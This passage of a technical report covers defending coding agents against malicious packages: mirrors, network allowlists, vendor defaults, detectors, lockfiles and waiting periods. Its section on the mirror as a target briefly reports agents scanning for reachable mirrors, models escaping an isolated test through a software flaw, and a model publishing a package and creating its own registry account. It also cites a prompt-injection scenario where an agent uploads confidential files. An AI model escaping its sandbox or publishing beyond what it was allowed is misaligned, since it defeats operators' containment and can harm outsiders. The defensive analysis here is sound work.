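| Bad install | Full copy | Caching proxy | Curated index | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An invented name nobody holds | Install fails | Install fails | Install fails | Install fails |
| 2. An invented name an attacker holds | Gets in after the next update | Gets in | Fails unless somebody approved it | Fails if the attacker registered it after the date |
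| 3. A lookalike of a real name | Gets in after the next update | Gets in | Fails unless somebody approved it | Fails if it is newer than the date |
| 4. A private name shadowed in public | Depends on which source has priority | Depends on which source has priority | Fails unless somebody approved the public package | Fails if the public package is newer than the date |
| 5. A real package with a malicious new release | Gets in after the next update | Gets in | Fails only if people approve versions as well as names | Fails if the release is newer than the date |
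| 6. An install redirected to an attacker's index | Gets in | Gets in | Gets in | Gets in |

Case 4 depends on how the server combines private and public packages. If it offers both and the highest version number takes priority, dependency confusion happens on the server instead of on the employee's machine. The company has to configure the server so that it always chooses the company's own packages over public ones with the same name.

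No mirror stops case 6, because the command bypasses it. Only a block on other addresses does that.

### Caching proxies and full copies

A caching proxy stores only what machines have requested and needs little upkeep. It should run nearly every task that works with the public registry, but it protects very little because it gives agents access to the same packages. The example configuration in *Publish packages*, part of the manual for the caching proxy velodex, uses PyPI's public list as the source of the cached index. An agent that requests a slopsquatted name through this proxy therefore gets the attacker's package.

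A proxy can be less safe than the registry behind it because it may keep supplying malware that the registry has removed. Suppose version 4.2 of a popular package contains malware, and PyPI removes it after three hours. If one machine installed 4.2 through the proxy in that time, the proxy still has the file. A proxy that refreshes its list of versions from PyPI will give a clean version to anyone who asks for the newest one, but it may still supply 4.2 to a project that asks for that number. A proxy that keeps its old list may keep giving 4.2 to everyone. Old malware does stay on mirrors; the one at Tsinghua University still held more than 2,010 affected versions.

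Proxies also forward failed requests to the registry, so names that a company's agents invent can end up in the registry's logs. The other three kinds of mirror can answer from their own storage, which keeps those names inside the company.

A full copy needs the most storage, since it holds hundreds of thousands of packages that no agent will request. Somebody also has to check that the update program processes deletions. Few tasks fail except those that need a release from the last few hours. A full copy delays malicious packages but does not filter them out, so a slopsquat that has been on PyPI for a week is in the copy too.

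The delay still has some value. In the earlier example of a three-hour attack on a popular package, direct access or a proxy would lead to 30,000 malicious installs, at 10,000 an hour. A full copy that updates once a day has a 3 in 24 chance of updating during those three hours. If it does, the malware stays until the next update, and a whole day of rollouts installs it:

3/24 × (24 × 10,000) = 30,000

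The expected number of malicious installs is the same, but the company avoids them entirely seven times out of eight. That is an improvement, since the first malicious install may do most of the harm. The day-long wait also gives the staff a chance to hear about the attack and delete the release from the copy. All of this assumes that the copy processes deletions, because otherwise the malware stays on the server indefinitely.

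### Curated indexes and snapshots

A curated index protects against more than the other kinds because an invented name fails even if an attacker has registered it, unless somebody has approved the package. A reviewer makes the same mistake as the agent if they approve a package because it has a plausible name and a sensible description on PyPI.

If reviewers approve package names, new releases of an approved package go in automatically, including malicious ones. Approving exact versions avoids this, but reviewers then have to look at every update. Dependencies add more work, since an approved package won't install unless its dependencies are in the index too. Arafat reports an average of 83.7 dependencies for popular npm packages, counting development tools.

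A curated index therefore takes a lot of staff time but little storage. It also breaks the most tasks, because any task that needs an unapproved package fails. This is most likely in open-ended tasks.

A snapshot needs no reviewers, and it excludes malicious packages and releases published after the company took it. But it includes every malicious package that was on the registry that day and keeps them after the registry removes them. A company can reduce this risk by waiting a few weeks before using a new snapshot and deleting whatever the registry has removed in the meantime.

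An old snapshot lacks recent security fixes, and tasks that need newer releases fail. Moving to a later snapshot brings in all the changes at once, so tasks that worked for months can break on the same day.

Several snapshots can take little more storage than one. PyPI never allows a file name to be reused, so snapshots from a hundred dates can share one store of files and differ only in their lists of which files existed on each date. A company could then give each training task a snapshot from the date of the project's code, which would also prevent drift and hide later releases that contain the answer.

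Curated indexes and snapshots also help with the reward problem described earlier, in which a training run can reward an agent for installing an attacker's package under the invented name N. If the mirror does not offer N, the install fails no matter who owns the name on PyPI, so the run cannot reward the agent for installing the attacker's package. The agent may still waste steps trying.

### Lists of addresses and lists of packages

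A network allowlist names the addresses that a machine may contact, and a package allowlist names the packages that it may install. The two are easy to confuse because people describe both as "allowing PyPI" or "allowing npm". Allowing a registry's address admits every package on it, including one uploaded an hour ago, so a network allowlist that includes the public registry does not protect against cases 2, 3 and 5.

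An allowlist can stop case 6. PhantomRaven's packages fetched their malware from the publisher's own server, and a sandbox that could reach only npm would have received an error. But many allowlists include general hosting services, where attackers can also put files. Anthropic's published default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions has wildcard entries that cover Amazon's and Google's cloud services. GitHub's *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, a German edition of its reference page, shows that the list for Copilot's cloud agent allows only four named folders on Google's storage service. Both lists allow the servers that deliver files from GitHub repositories, and anyone can create a repository.

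Most network allowlists cannot act as package allowlists, but some can come close. GitHub lets administrators limit a rule for Copilot to one path on a server, so a rule could in principle admit a single package. This works better for npm than for PyPI. An error message quoted in *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, shows that an npm file's address has the package's name right after the registry's address. PyPI delivers its files from a separate server, and the examples in PyPI's *Legacy API* show file addresses that begin with a long code and have the package's name only at the end. An administrator could restrict which PyPI listings an agent reads but would have to open the whole file server. The agent could then download any file whose address it already had, even if the package's listing was blocked.

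Each rule would also have to cover every dependency, and the administrator would first have to turn off GitHub's recommended list, which admits whole registries. A curated index does the same job with less effort.

### What cloud coding agents allow by default

Three widely used products run coding agents on the vendor's own machines. Their documentation from 2026 shows different defaults.

| Product | Network access while the agent works | Public registries reachable by default? | Network access during setup |
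|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex cloud | Off | No | Unrestricted |
| Claude Code on the web | Limited to a list, with package managers allowed | Yes | Same limits as for the agent |
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent | Limited to a recommended list | Yes | Outside the firewall |

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says that Codex runs setup scripts with full internet access, then runs the agent without it unless the user enables it. Users who enable it can start from an empty allowlist, allow everything, or choose a preset called "Common dependencies", which includes the addresses of npm and PyPI.

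In Claude Code, a new environment defaults to "Limited" with "Allow package managers" turned on, so sessions can install from npm, PyPI and the main registries for Ruby and Rust. A user can turn that option off and list specific addresses instead, or choose "None", which makes installs fail.

Copilot's firewall and its recommended allowlist, which covers the registries of twelve programming languages, are both on by default. If the agent tries to contact a blocked address, GitHub adds a warning to the proposed code change with the address and the command, so reviewers may notice an install redirected to an unlisted registry. The warning would not appear for an invented package name, because the registry itself is on the list. GitHub also warns that the firewall covers only commands the agent runs in its shell and that sophisticated attacks may get around it.

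GitHub chose a different default for its other agent product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents as part of a project's automated jobs. The default allows access to basic infrastructure, according to GitHub's *Network Permissions*, but a project has to add the Python and JavaScript registries explicitly.

Codex has the safest default against package names that the model invents while working. It installs packages during the setup phase, using names from a script and the project's files. A misspelled name or hidden index in those files still takes effect during setup, when network access is unrestricted.

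Saved environments can also preserve a malicious package. If a setup script finishes within about five minutes, Claude Code saves a copy of the file system and starts later sessions from it for roughly seven days. If the script installs a malicious release during the few hours it is available, sessions that start days later still contain it. Codex also saves environments, and on Business and Enterprise plans all users of an environment share the saved version, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, so one bad setup could reach a whole team. In both products, changing the setup script forces a fresh build, which is worth doing after a registry announces malware.

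An agent without network access may be unable to install the packages it needs. In the forum post about pnpm, a user complains that Codex could not install the project's dependencies and so could not run the tests on its own changes. In *Randomly blocked Internet Access in Codex despite unrestricted-Access Setting*, another user explains that Codex usually chooses the packages and that nobody knows beforehand which ones it will need, so the user gave it unrestricted access. Access to one registry would probably have been enough. Two complaints are too few to show how common this problem is, but they do show why somebody might turn off a safe default.

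OpenAI says that when its own staff use Codex, a "managed network policy" allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Such a policy would require approval before Codex connected to an attacker's package index, but not before it downloaded a new package from an allowed registry.

Products also differ in how far an organisation can enforce its settings. An organisation that uses Copilot can fix the firewall settings for all its repositories and forbid extra allowlist entries. In Claude Code, administrators can't impose an allowlist on every member's environments. They can create a shared environment with the right settings, but members can still use their own.

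### Can an address rule stop an agent from publishing?

Blocking uploads protects outsiders, as the Mythos 5 incident showed, and also protects the company's data. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that hostile instructions could lead an agent with access to npm to publish confidential files there as a package. Whether an address rule can prevent this depends on the registry.

PyPI uses different addresses for installing and publishing packages. Installers read the list of files from pypi.org and download them from files.pythonhosted.org, while PyPI's *Upload API* gives upload.pypi.org for publishing. An allowlist with only the first two addresses lets an agent install packages but not upload them. A proposal on Python's website notes that PyPI's upload interface creates a new project only when somebody uploads a file, so the allowlist should also stop the agent from claiming an unregistered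 name.

npm uses the same address for publishing and installing packages. An example in Tessl's guide to npm's publishing library sends a new package to registry.npmjs.org, and the failed install in the forum post used that address too. A rule that allows or blocks the whole server therefore cannot allow installs while blocking publishing.

Even on PyPI, the separation between download and upload servers depends on how a product interprets its list. Docker's *Policies*, on its sandboxes for agents, explains that an entry for a domain does not cover its subdomains unless it begins with a wildcard. But Docker's example for package managers uses "*.pypi.org", which also admits the upload server. Claude Science's list has the same wildcard. In Copilot's custom rules, a plain domain covers its subdomains automatically, so "pypi.org" would admit the upload server too.

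OpenAI does not spell out whether an allowlist entry in Codex also covers subdomains, but its preset suggests that it does. The preset lists pythonhosted.org, while PyPI serves its files from files.pythonhosted.org, so installs would fail if subdomains were not covered. The entry for pypi.org presumably covers upload.pypi.org as well.

Codex also lets a user restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which fetch information, and block those that send data, such as POST and PUT. This should prevent the agent from publishing to either PyPI or npm. PyPI takes uploads as POST requests. Verdaccio, a server for private npm packages, takes them as PUT requests, according to the directory API Evangelist, and npm's own registry presumably does too, since the same tools publish to both. The restriction is optional, so a user who switches on the preset list and changes nothing else may leave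 publishing open.

Publishing also requires credentials. Claude Code can store a key outside the sandbox and add it to requests after they leave, so that neither the agent nor a malicious package can read it. Anthropic never adds these keys to requests for registry.npmjs.org, so an agent cannot use one to publish on npm. It also excludes pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org, but not upload.pypi.org, so a PyPI token that a user stored for the upload address might still let the agent publish. If a token is in an ordinary environment variable instead, any command the agent runs can read it. An agent without credentials may also be able to open its own account, as Mythos 5 did.

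A mirror can solve the problem for both registries. If the sandbox can reach only the mirror, and the mirror does not forward uploads, the agent has no route to the public registry.

### Checking a package before installing it

Companies that leave a registry open can still check each package before installing it. These checks usually cover whether the package exists, its age, its download count and how closely its name resembles that of a popular package. Bagmar and Saraf's pre-install hook combines three of these signals with others.

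An existence check catches only case 1. Checking a package's age is more useful against slopsquatting, because an attacker has to register the invented name after models begin to produce it. In the 2024 detector trial on PyPI, roughly one new package in 38 was malicious, so a rule against all new packages would also have rejected about 37 harmless ones for each malicious one. This would probably matter little to a training run, since few tasks need a package that is only days old. An attacker can get around the rule by waiting, and the rule doesn't catch a malicious new release of an old package. Waiting periods, the subject of the next section, apply the same idea to each release.

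Download counts separate most malware from popular packages. The malicious packages in the 2024 trial drew about 180 downloads each, so a minimum of 1,000 would have excluded the typical one. But Lanyado's huggingface-cli package, which had more than 30,000 downloads, would have passed. The invented names that attract the most victims would pass such a check soonest. Attackers can also inflate the counts with automated downloads.

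A similarity check is designed for case 3, but it also catches invented names that are one character away from a popular package's name. It misses invented names that don't resemble a popular one, and it wrongly flags legitimate packages with similar names.

All these checks have to cover every package an install brings in, not only the one named in the command. In PromptMink, for example, the malware was in a dependency.

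### Two detectors from 2026

Two research groups have built detectors from these signals. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, June 2026) describes one that reads the import lines in Python code and looks up each name on PyPI, using a table for 15 common import names that differ from the package name. If PyPI has no such package, the detector reports the name as invented, with a probability of about 0.98. If the package exists but is less than 180 days old, the detector checks its public record for three warning signs.

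| The package is less than 180 days old and has | Probability that something is wrong |
|---|---|
| only one release | 0.40 |
| no named author | 0.30 |
| an empty or one-word description | 0.25 |

If several apply, the detector uses the highest. The three values are the researchers' own estimates, which they intend to update with experience. Each is a fraction, such as 3/10 for a missing author. A confirmed bad package adds one to the top and the bottom, while a false alarm adds one to the bottom only. Four confirmed bad packages in a row would turn 3/10 into 7/14, or 0.5. Until one of the values reaches 0.5, a company that blocks packages at that probability will never block one because of its public record, and can only send it to a person for review.

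The team tested the detector on 1,734 code samples from six models, 244 of which contained an invented name. Precision is the share of warnings that were correct, and recall is the share of invented names that the detector caught.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup on PyPI only | 95.6% | 88.1% |
| Lookup plus public record | 91.5% | 88.1% |

These figures do not measure how well the detector finds slopsquats. The researchers counted a name as invented only if PyPI did not have it, so a registered slopsquat would have counted as a correct answer. The public record added ten warnings, which all counted as errors for the same reason. They concerned two real packages that some test requests had asked for by name. Hillah and colleagues do not claim that either package is malicious, and OSV had no malware record for either. The detector gave both a score of 0.30, so a blocking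 threshold of 0.5 would have let them through.

The paper is also inconsistent about the errors. According to the paper, the lookup-only detector never raised a warning where the reference lookup had not, but 95.6% precision on 225 warnings means about ten were wrong. The detector also missed 29 invented names.

Precision would be lower in ordinary use. A hundred of the 289 requests deliberately named obscure or made-up libraries, which made invented names common. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 answers contain an invented name and the detector's error rates stay the same. It would catch 88 of them and raise about 66 false alarms, because it wrongly flagged ten of the 1,490 clean samples in the test (0.67%). Only about 57% of its warnings would be correct.

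The remaining 189 requests came from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks that rely heavily on libraries. The six models invented no names in 1,134 answers to these requests, whereas Churilov found rates of 3.6% to 5.0% per mention. But BigCodeBench tasks mostly involve well-known libraries, and Churilov's requests left models more room to choose. The BigCodeBench results are therefore too narrow to support Hillah and colleagues' conclusion that modern models hardly ever invent packages in realistic use.

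The detector that Raj and Sahu published in August adds a classifier to the lookup. The classifier uses ten features of a package, including how similar its name is to 15,000 popular names. Two features, the number of maintainers PyPI lists and whether the record links to GitHub, account for 82% of its decisions. On packages it had not seen in training, the classifier averaged 0.98 on a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. A rule using only those two features scored 0.99.

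Both scores are almost certainly too optimistic. Each of the seven models' test sets contained 2 to 12 invented names, so one error can change a score a lot. Raj and Sahu also point out that the PyPI interface shows no maintainers for most projects, which makes the most important feature unreliable for live packages. The classifier treats new, legitimate packages as suspicious for months. An attacker can add a GitHub link to a package for free, but Raj and Sahu did not test the classifier against faked records.

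The system had a high alarm rate. It still flagged a name in 72 of 300 requests after all the retries, and after a larger model had taken over where necessary. However, many of the requests were designed to provoke invented package names, and correct import lines may have triggered some of the warnings.

Neither group tested its detector on known slopsquats, so the share of real attacks these checks would stop is unknown. On this evidence, a warning from a metadata check justifies having a person look at the package, but passing the check is not a reason to trust it.

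### The mirror as a target

A mirror can itself be a risk because it is software that an agent can reach. In a sandbox with no other connection, it may be the only program that can contact the outside world, which makes it an obvious place to look for a way out. DeepSeek's agents have scanned for reachable mirrors while looking for answers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw. A company therefore has to assume that a mirror may have such flaws too.

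The danger depends on the kind of mirror. A caching proxy fetches packages on demand, so it needs an internet connection while agents are using it. A full copy, a curated index or a snapshot can be served offline, because a separate machine can download the files and pass them to the server that agents use. An agent that took over that offline server would gain access to public packages but not to the internet.

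An agent could still do damage if it could change the mirror's files. Many rollouts install from the same server, so one altered package would reach all of them. Some mirrors can also accept new packages. velodex can host a company's own uploads beside its cached copy of PyPI, but it accepts none until the operator sets a secret token. If an agent could read that token inside its sandbox, it could publish a package that later rollouts install. An operator can prevent both by making the files read-only and keeping the token out of the sandbox.

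These risks are smaller than those of direct access, which exposes an agent to everything on the public registry and, on npm, also lets it publish packages unless another rule blocks that. They are still a reason to choose a simple server without outside connections over a proxy with many functions, and to keep the mirror's logs on a different machine. A record of which rollout installed which version is of little use if an agent could have edited it.

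## Pinned lockfiles, hashes and waiting periods

A mirror limits what agents across a whole company can fetch. Developers can also limit what a single project fetches by recording exactly which releases it uses and setting the installer to reject releases that are only hours old. Both measures work with the public registry, so they need no extra server.

### Three things called pinning

Developers use the word "pinning" for three practices:

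- Version pinning fixes the version of a direct dependency, meaning a package that the project itself names.
- Transitive pinning fixes the version of every package in the install, including those that only other packages need.
- Hash pinning fixes the contents of each file. It records the file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's bytes. Changing one byte changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same code.

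Most lockfiles contain both the transitive versions and the hashes.

Suppose a project uses K, a made-up package, and K needs another made-up package, L. The project asks for K 2.0 or later. On 1 March the newest releases are K 2.3 and L 1.8, and a developer creates a lockfile:

| Package | Version | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| K | 2.3 | 3f9a… |
| L | 1.8 | b71c… |

When another machine installs from this lockfile, the installer downloads the two listed files and does not look for newer versions. It computes each file's hash and compares it with the recorded one. If they differ, it stops with an error before installing the file.

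On 5 March, an attacker steals the password of L's publisher and releases L 1.9, which contains malware. What an install fetches that day depends on what the project has pinned:

| The project pins | Version of L that arrives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9, with malware |
| The version of K | 1.9, with malware |
| The versions of K and L | 1.8 |
| The versions and hashes of K and L | 1.8 |

Hashes matter when a file changes but its version number does not. If somebody broke into a mirror and replaced its copy of version 1.8 of a package, an install that checked only versions would accept the new file, but one that checked hashes would stop.

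Nobody can replace an existing file on PyPI. But whoever controls L's account could add a file to an old release, for example a wheel to L 1.8, which had only a source archive. pip prefers wheels, so a project that pinned only versions would get the new file. Willison (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, which closes most of this gap.

### Which commands obey the lockfile

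Some common install commands follow the lockfile, some rewrite it and some ignore it. In the table, package.json is the file that lists a JavaScript project's direct dependencies.

| Command | What it does with the lockfile |
|---|---|
| npm ci | Installs exactly what the lockfile lists, never changes it, and stops if it conflicts with package.json |
| npm install | Keeps the locked versions if they still fit package.json, and otherwise rewrites the lockfile |
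| npm install with a package name | Adds the package and rewrites the lockfile |
| pip install with a package name | Ignores any lockfile |
| pip install with --require-hashes and a requirements file | Stops unless the file gives an exact version and a matching hash for every package, including transitive dependencies |
| uv sync | Rewrites the lockfile if the project's requirements have changed, then installs from it |
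| uv sync --locked | Stops if the lockfile is out of date |
| uv sync --frozen | Installs from the lockfile without checking whether it is out of date |
| uv pip install | Ignores the project's lockfile |

uv is a fast alternative to pip. pip's hash-checking mode also switches itself on if any line of the requirements file includes a hash, so a package that somebody adds later without a hash causes an error.

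An agent usually installs a new package by name, and no command that accepts a name restricts the install to what is already in the lockfile. A lockfile therefore protects only the packages a project already has, not new ones an agent chooses.

### Lockfiles and the six bad installs

How much a lockfile protects against each bad install depends on whether it was written before or after the mistake. The last column shows a seven-day waiting period with no exceptions.

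| Bad install | Sound lockfile | Lockfile that recorded the mistake | Seven-day waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An invented name nobody holds | Does not arise | Does not arise, because the install failed | Install fails anyway |
| 2. An invented name an attacker holds | Keeps it out | Repeats it | Keeps it out for the first seven days |
| 3. A lookalike of a real name | Keeps it out | Repeats it | Keeps it out for the first seven days |
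| 4. A private name shadowed in public | Keeps it out if the installer checks hashes | Repeats it | Keeps it out for the first seven days |
| 5. A real package with a malicious new release | Keeps it out | Repeats it until the registry removes the release | Keeps it out if the registry removes it within seven days |
| 6. An install redirected to an attacker's index | Rejects any file with a different hash | Repeats it | Little help, because the attacker's server supplies the dates |

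The second column assumes that the agent installs from the lockfile. If the agent instead runs "pip install" with a new name, it can still make any of the six mistakes.

### When the agent writes the lockfile

Suppose an agent adds a package to the example project on 5 March and updates everything else too, to resolve a version conflict. The new lockfile lists L 1.9 with the correct hash of the malware. A colleague who runs "npm ci" the next day gets the same malware, and the installer reports no problem because the file matches the hash.

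After the registry removes L 1.9, installs from this lockfile fail, which at least alerts somebody. If the company installs through a caching proxy that kept the file, the installs may still succeed.

If an agent installs an attacker's package under an invented name, the lockfile lists it like any other package. Bagmar and Saraf point out that even with pinned hashes, nothing in the install process checks that the package is the one the developer intended. They also found a misspelling of tqdm, a popular progress-bar package, in more than 960 requirements files on GitHub, though that count includes copies of the same project.

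An agent or attacker who can edit a lockfile can change both a file's address and its hash, so that the installer fetches a file from another server and accepts it. Reviewers may miss the edit because one new dependency can change hundreds of lines in the lockfile.

Agents seem to add dependencies rarely in ordinary work. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by agents and found that 1.3% added a dependency. Of those, 75% specified a version. Models without tools do worse, rarely mentioning versions, but a version number in a project's dependency list does not pin transitive dependencies or hashes.

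In a training run, the harness can keep the approved lockfile outside the sandbox and install from it before the agent starts. It can also compare the agent's lockfile with the approved one afterwards and list any new package names. Neither step stops an agent with a shell from running another install command, so the company also needs a mirror or an address rule.

### Why pinning direct dependencies can fail

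He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, found that version pinning, which security guides often recommend, is a poor defence on npm when used alone. They simulated how the dependencies of a large sample of packages and projects would have changed over 12 months, then estimated the effect of pinning the direct dependencies. As expected, pinning left projects with more outdated and vulnerable packages. It did not reduce exposure to malicious updates, and could increase it, in projects with at least 498 direct and transitive dependencies, which made up 26% of the GitHub projects in the sample.

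He and colleagues attribute the increase to the way npm chooses versions. npm tries to share one copy of a package among everything that needs it. If a project pins package L to version 1.5 but package K requires L 1.8 or later, npm installs a second copy of L for K, and the project then needs the dependencies of both copies. Pinning one package can therefore add other packages whose versions can still change.

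This result is about version pinning. A lockfile avoids the problem by fixing the version of every package, but He and colleagues note two limits of npm's lockfile. First, a package's publisher cannot pass its lockfile on to the people who install the package, so an agent that installs K by name gets the newest L that K allows, whatever K's own lockfile lists. Second, lockfiles are too complicated to maintain by hand, so developers regenerate them, and each time the installer can bring in new releases.

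One paper recommends coordinated pinning. In its simulations, pinning the dependencies of 100 carefully chosen npm packages cut the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass their complete sets of pinned dependencies on to their users. That would require npm to change its installer, so a company cannot get this larger reduction by itself.

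### Waiting periods

Lockfiles sometimes have to change, and a waiting period makes updates safer by refusing releases newer than a set age. In the earlier example of a three-hour attack on a popular package, a strict one-day waiting period would prevent all 30,000 malicious installs, because the registry would remove the release before the day was up.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) lists waiting periods in npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and uv. Renovate and GitHub's Dependabot, two bots that propose newer versions of a project's dependencies, also offer them. Renovate introduced its option in 2019 because npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it, which can break projects that have already updated to it. The options that appeared in 2025 and 2026 are mainly meant to stop malware.

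A waiting period in an update bot such as Dependabot covers only the updates that the bot proposes. It has no effect when an agent runs "npm install" in the same project, so a company that runs agents needs to set the waiting period in the installer.

The installer's waiting period can also have exceptions. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, explains that pnpm has had a one-day waiting period by default since version 11, but still installs a more recent release if no older one fits the request. A request for one exact version, or for a package first published an hour ago, would therefore succeed. That makes the default weak against slopsquatting, where every release may be new. Since version 11.1.3, a waiting period that the user sets explicitly has no such exception. In that case, pnpm also re-checks the versions in the lockfile and stops if one is too new, unless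 the user has told it to trust the file.

Tanaka and colleagues found that only 135 (9.2%) of 1,462 popular GitHub projects that use Dependabot had set a waiting period by the end of April 2026, ten months after GitHub introduced the option. Seven days was the most common choice. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could identify one, and many of those developers were responding to a warning from a tool that checks configuration files. None of the 135 projects had abandoned waiting periods altogether.

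### How long malicious releases stay up

A waiting period works if somebody finds and removes the malware before the period ends. The attack on axios, a widely used JavaScript package for sending web requests, is one of the better documented cases. Openwall (2026) quotes the lead maintainer's account of how attackers used a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting to get malware onto his computer, which gave them his npm login.

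On 31 March 2026 they published two malicious releases, axios 1.14.1 and, 39 minutes later, 0.30.4, which reached projects still using the older line. Datadog Security Labs found that the code of axios 1.14.1 was identical to that of the previous version. The only meaningful change was a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, which contained the malware and had a name similar to that of the real package crypto-js. Endor Labs reports that the attackers had published a first version of plain-crypto-js about 18 hours before the axios releases, to avoid alarms about brand-new packages.

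Attacks on two PyPI packages followed a similar pattern. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers malicious versions of LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models, and Telnyx, a package for telephone services. The attackers used an access token that had leaked through an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner. The times below for both packages come from a summary of PyPI's report on the blog of lilMONSTER, a company that sells security help to small businesses, so they are less certain than the axios times.

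| Malicious release | Published (UTC) | Time online |
|---|---|---|
| axios 1.14.1 | 31 March 2026, 00:21 | About 3 h 30 min |
| axios 0.30.4 | 31 March 2026, 01:00 | About 2 h 51 min |
| plain-crypto-js 4.2.1 | 30 March 2026, 23:59 | About 3 h 26 min |
| LiteLLM releases | March 2026 | 2 h 32 min |
| Telnyx releases | March 2026 | 3 h 42 min |

The axios figures are from Endor Labs. Datadog Security Labs gives a shorter window for the attack, from 00:21 to 03:25. The two accounts are consistent if npm removed plain-crypto-js at 03:25 and the axios releases, by then harmless, about 25 minutes later. Either way, a one-day waiting period would have blocked every release in the table, as well as the first version of plain-crypto-js, which was less than 22 hours old when npm removed it.

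Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026, in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish under a real package's name. Some were releases of packages hit by Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in 2025. The 41 releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day waiting period would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day period would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

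These figures come from a small set of well-known attacks on packages that many people watch. Only 17 of the removal times are exact, and most of the others are upper bounds. Santos-Grueiro also measured how long public warnings took to appear for a much larger set of 4,229 malicious npm versions. A warning came within one day for 76%, within seven days for 83% and within 30 days for 90%. Warnings often follow removal, so the malware may have been online for less time than the warning took to appear. But both sets leave out malware that nobody has found.

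Slopsquats may last longer because a package under an invented name has few users and no maintainer to notice a strange release. Most of the PhantomRaven packages that Endor Labs identified were still on npm in March 2026, weeks or months after their publication, so a waiting period of a week would have done little against them. Waiting periods are a strong defence against hijacked popular packages (case 5) but a weak one against cases 2 and 3.

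### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

Willison calls waiting periods perhaps the best current defence, in the hope that attacks will be "spotted by someone else" during the wait. The obvious objection is that if everybody waits a week, nobody will have installed the malware and spotted the attack before everybody installs it on the eighth day.

Security companies inspect new releases automatically, so this is a less serious problem than it would be if only victims found malware. ThreatBlock's *Axios npm Package Compromised* reports that Elastic Security Labs filed a warning about axios at 01:50, 89 minutes after the first malicious release, because its automated monitoring had flagged unusual behaviour. ThreatBlock is a little-known site, and the removal time it gives differs slightly from the one in other sources. The package that Claude Mythos 5 published during its test is better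 evidence, since the 15 systems that ran it within the hour probably all belonged to security vendors.

The objection still partly holds for malware that scanners miss. Attackers could write code that stays inactive for two weeks or only runs on certain machines, so a waiting period would only delay the harm. The median of 3.1 hours also comes from a period when few projects waited, so early victims may have helped find some of the malware. Nobody has measured how quickly scanners alone would find it.

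### The cost of old versions

Pinning and waiting both keep old versions in use longer, including some with security flaws that a newer release fixes. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) calls a dependency a stale pin if a project publishes a new release while still pinned to an outdated version of it. The project's developers may then miss security fixes.

Agents may add to the problem by choosing old versions, as they did in Bagmar and Saraf's tests when a project listed an old version. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people, checking each added or updated dependency against the security flaws that were public when the change was submitted.

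| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known flaw | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of those, a repaired version existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Of those, the repair required a new major version | 36.8% | 12.9% |

A new major version may change how a package works, so an agent's bad choice is often harder to undo. People's pull requests removed 1,975 flaws and introduced 659, while agents' pull requests removed 826 and introduced 924.

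The comparison does not show that agents are worse at the same work, because Singla and colleagues do not know whether agents and people had similar tasks. On average, people's pull requests changed nearly ten dependencies and agents' changed fewer than two, so the people were probably doing more large maintenance updates. The difference in flawed versions is also small in absolute terms, about eight more per thousand choices.

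Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) propose *YUL*, a hook for coding agents that checks each dependency before the agent writes it into a project's files or runs an install command that names a version. If the version is not the latest, YUL blocks the action and gives the agent the version to use. It also blocks package names that are not in the registry.

They gave 60 programming tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode, another harness. Without YUL, Opus chose an old version in 29% of runs that used the expected dependency, and DeepSeek in 39%. Most of Opus's old versions were in files for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, where both models chose an old version every time. The rates fall to 10% and 22% when the GitHub Actions runs are excluded. For npm and PyPI packages, neither model chose an old version in any run, mostly because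 they used commands that fetch the latest release.

In runs where the model first chose an old version, the agent with YUL ended up on the latest release 93% of the time with Opus and 96% with DeepSeek. DeepSeek sometimes treated YUL's message as a possible prompt injection because it mentioned releases newer than the model's training data. Opus did not, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to Claude Code's instruction to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user.

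YUL counts any version but the latest as old, whether or not it has a known flaw, so these rates do not measure danger. Its rule also conflicts with a waiting period. At 02:00 on 31 March 2026, the latest version of axios was the malicious 1.14.1. If an agent had chosen the safe 1.14.0, YUL would have blocked it and required 1.14.1. If an attacker had registered an invented name, YUL would accept the name and require the attacker's newest release.

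Developers can combine the two rules by requiring the newest release that is at least a week old, with an exception for releases that fix a known flaw. They would have to check such exceptions, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. Sharma and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Blocking install scripts

In the axios attack, the malware was in a package that axios's code never imported, so it ran only because npm executed the package's install script. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that organisations were protected if a lockfile pinned axios to a specific version or if their automated builds disabled install scripts. After the attack, npm version 12 disabled dependencies' install scripts by default.

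The protection works only against attacks that use install scripts, since malware in axios's own code would have run on import. Python users can reduce the risk at installation by telling pip to accept only wheels, which stops it from running a package's build code, but packages without a wheel then fail to install.

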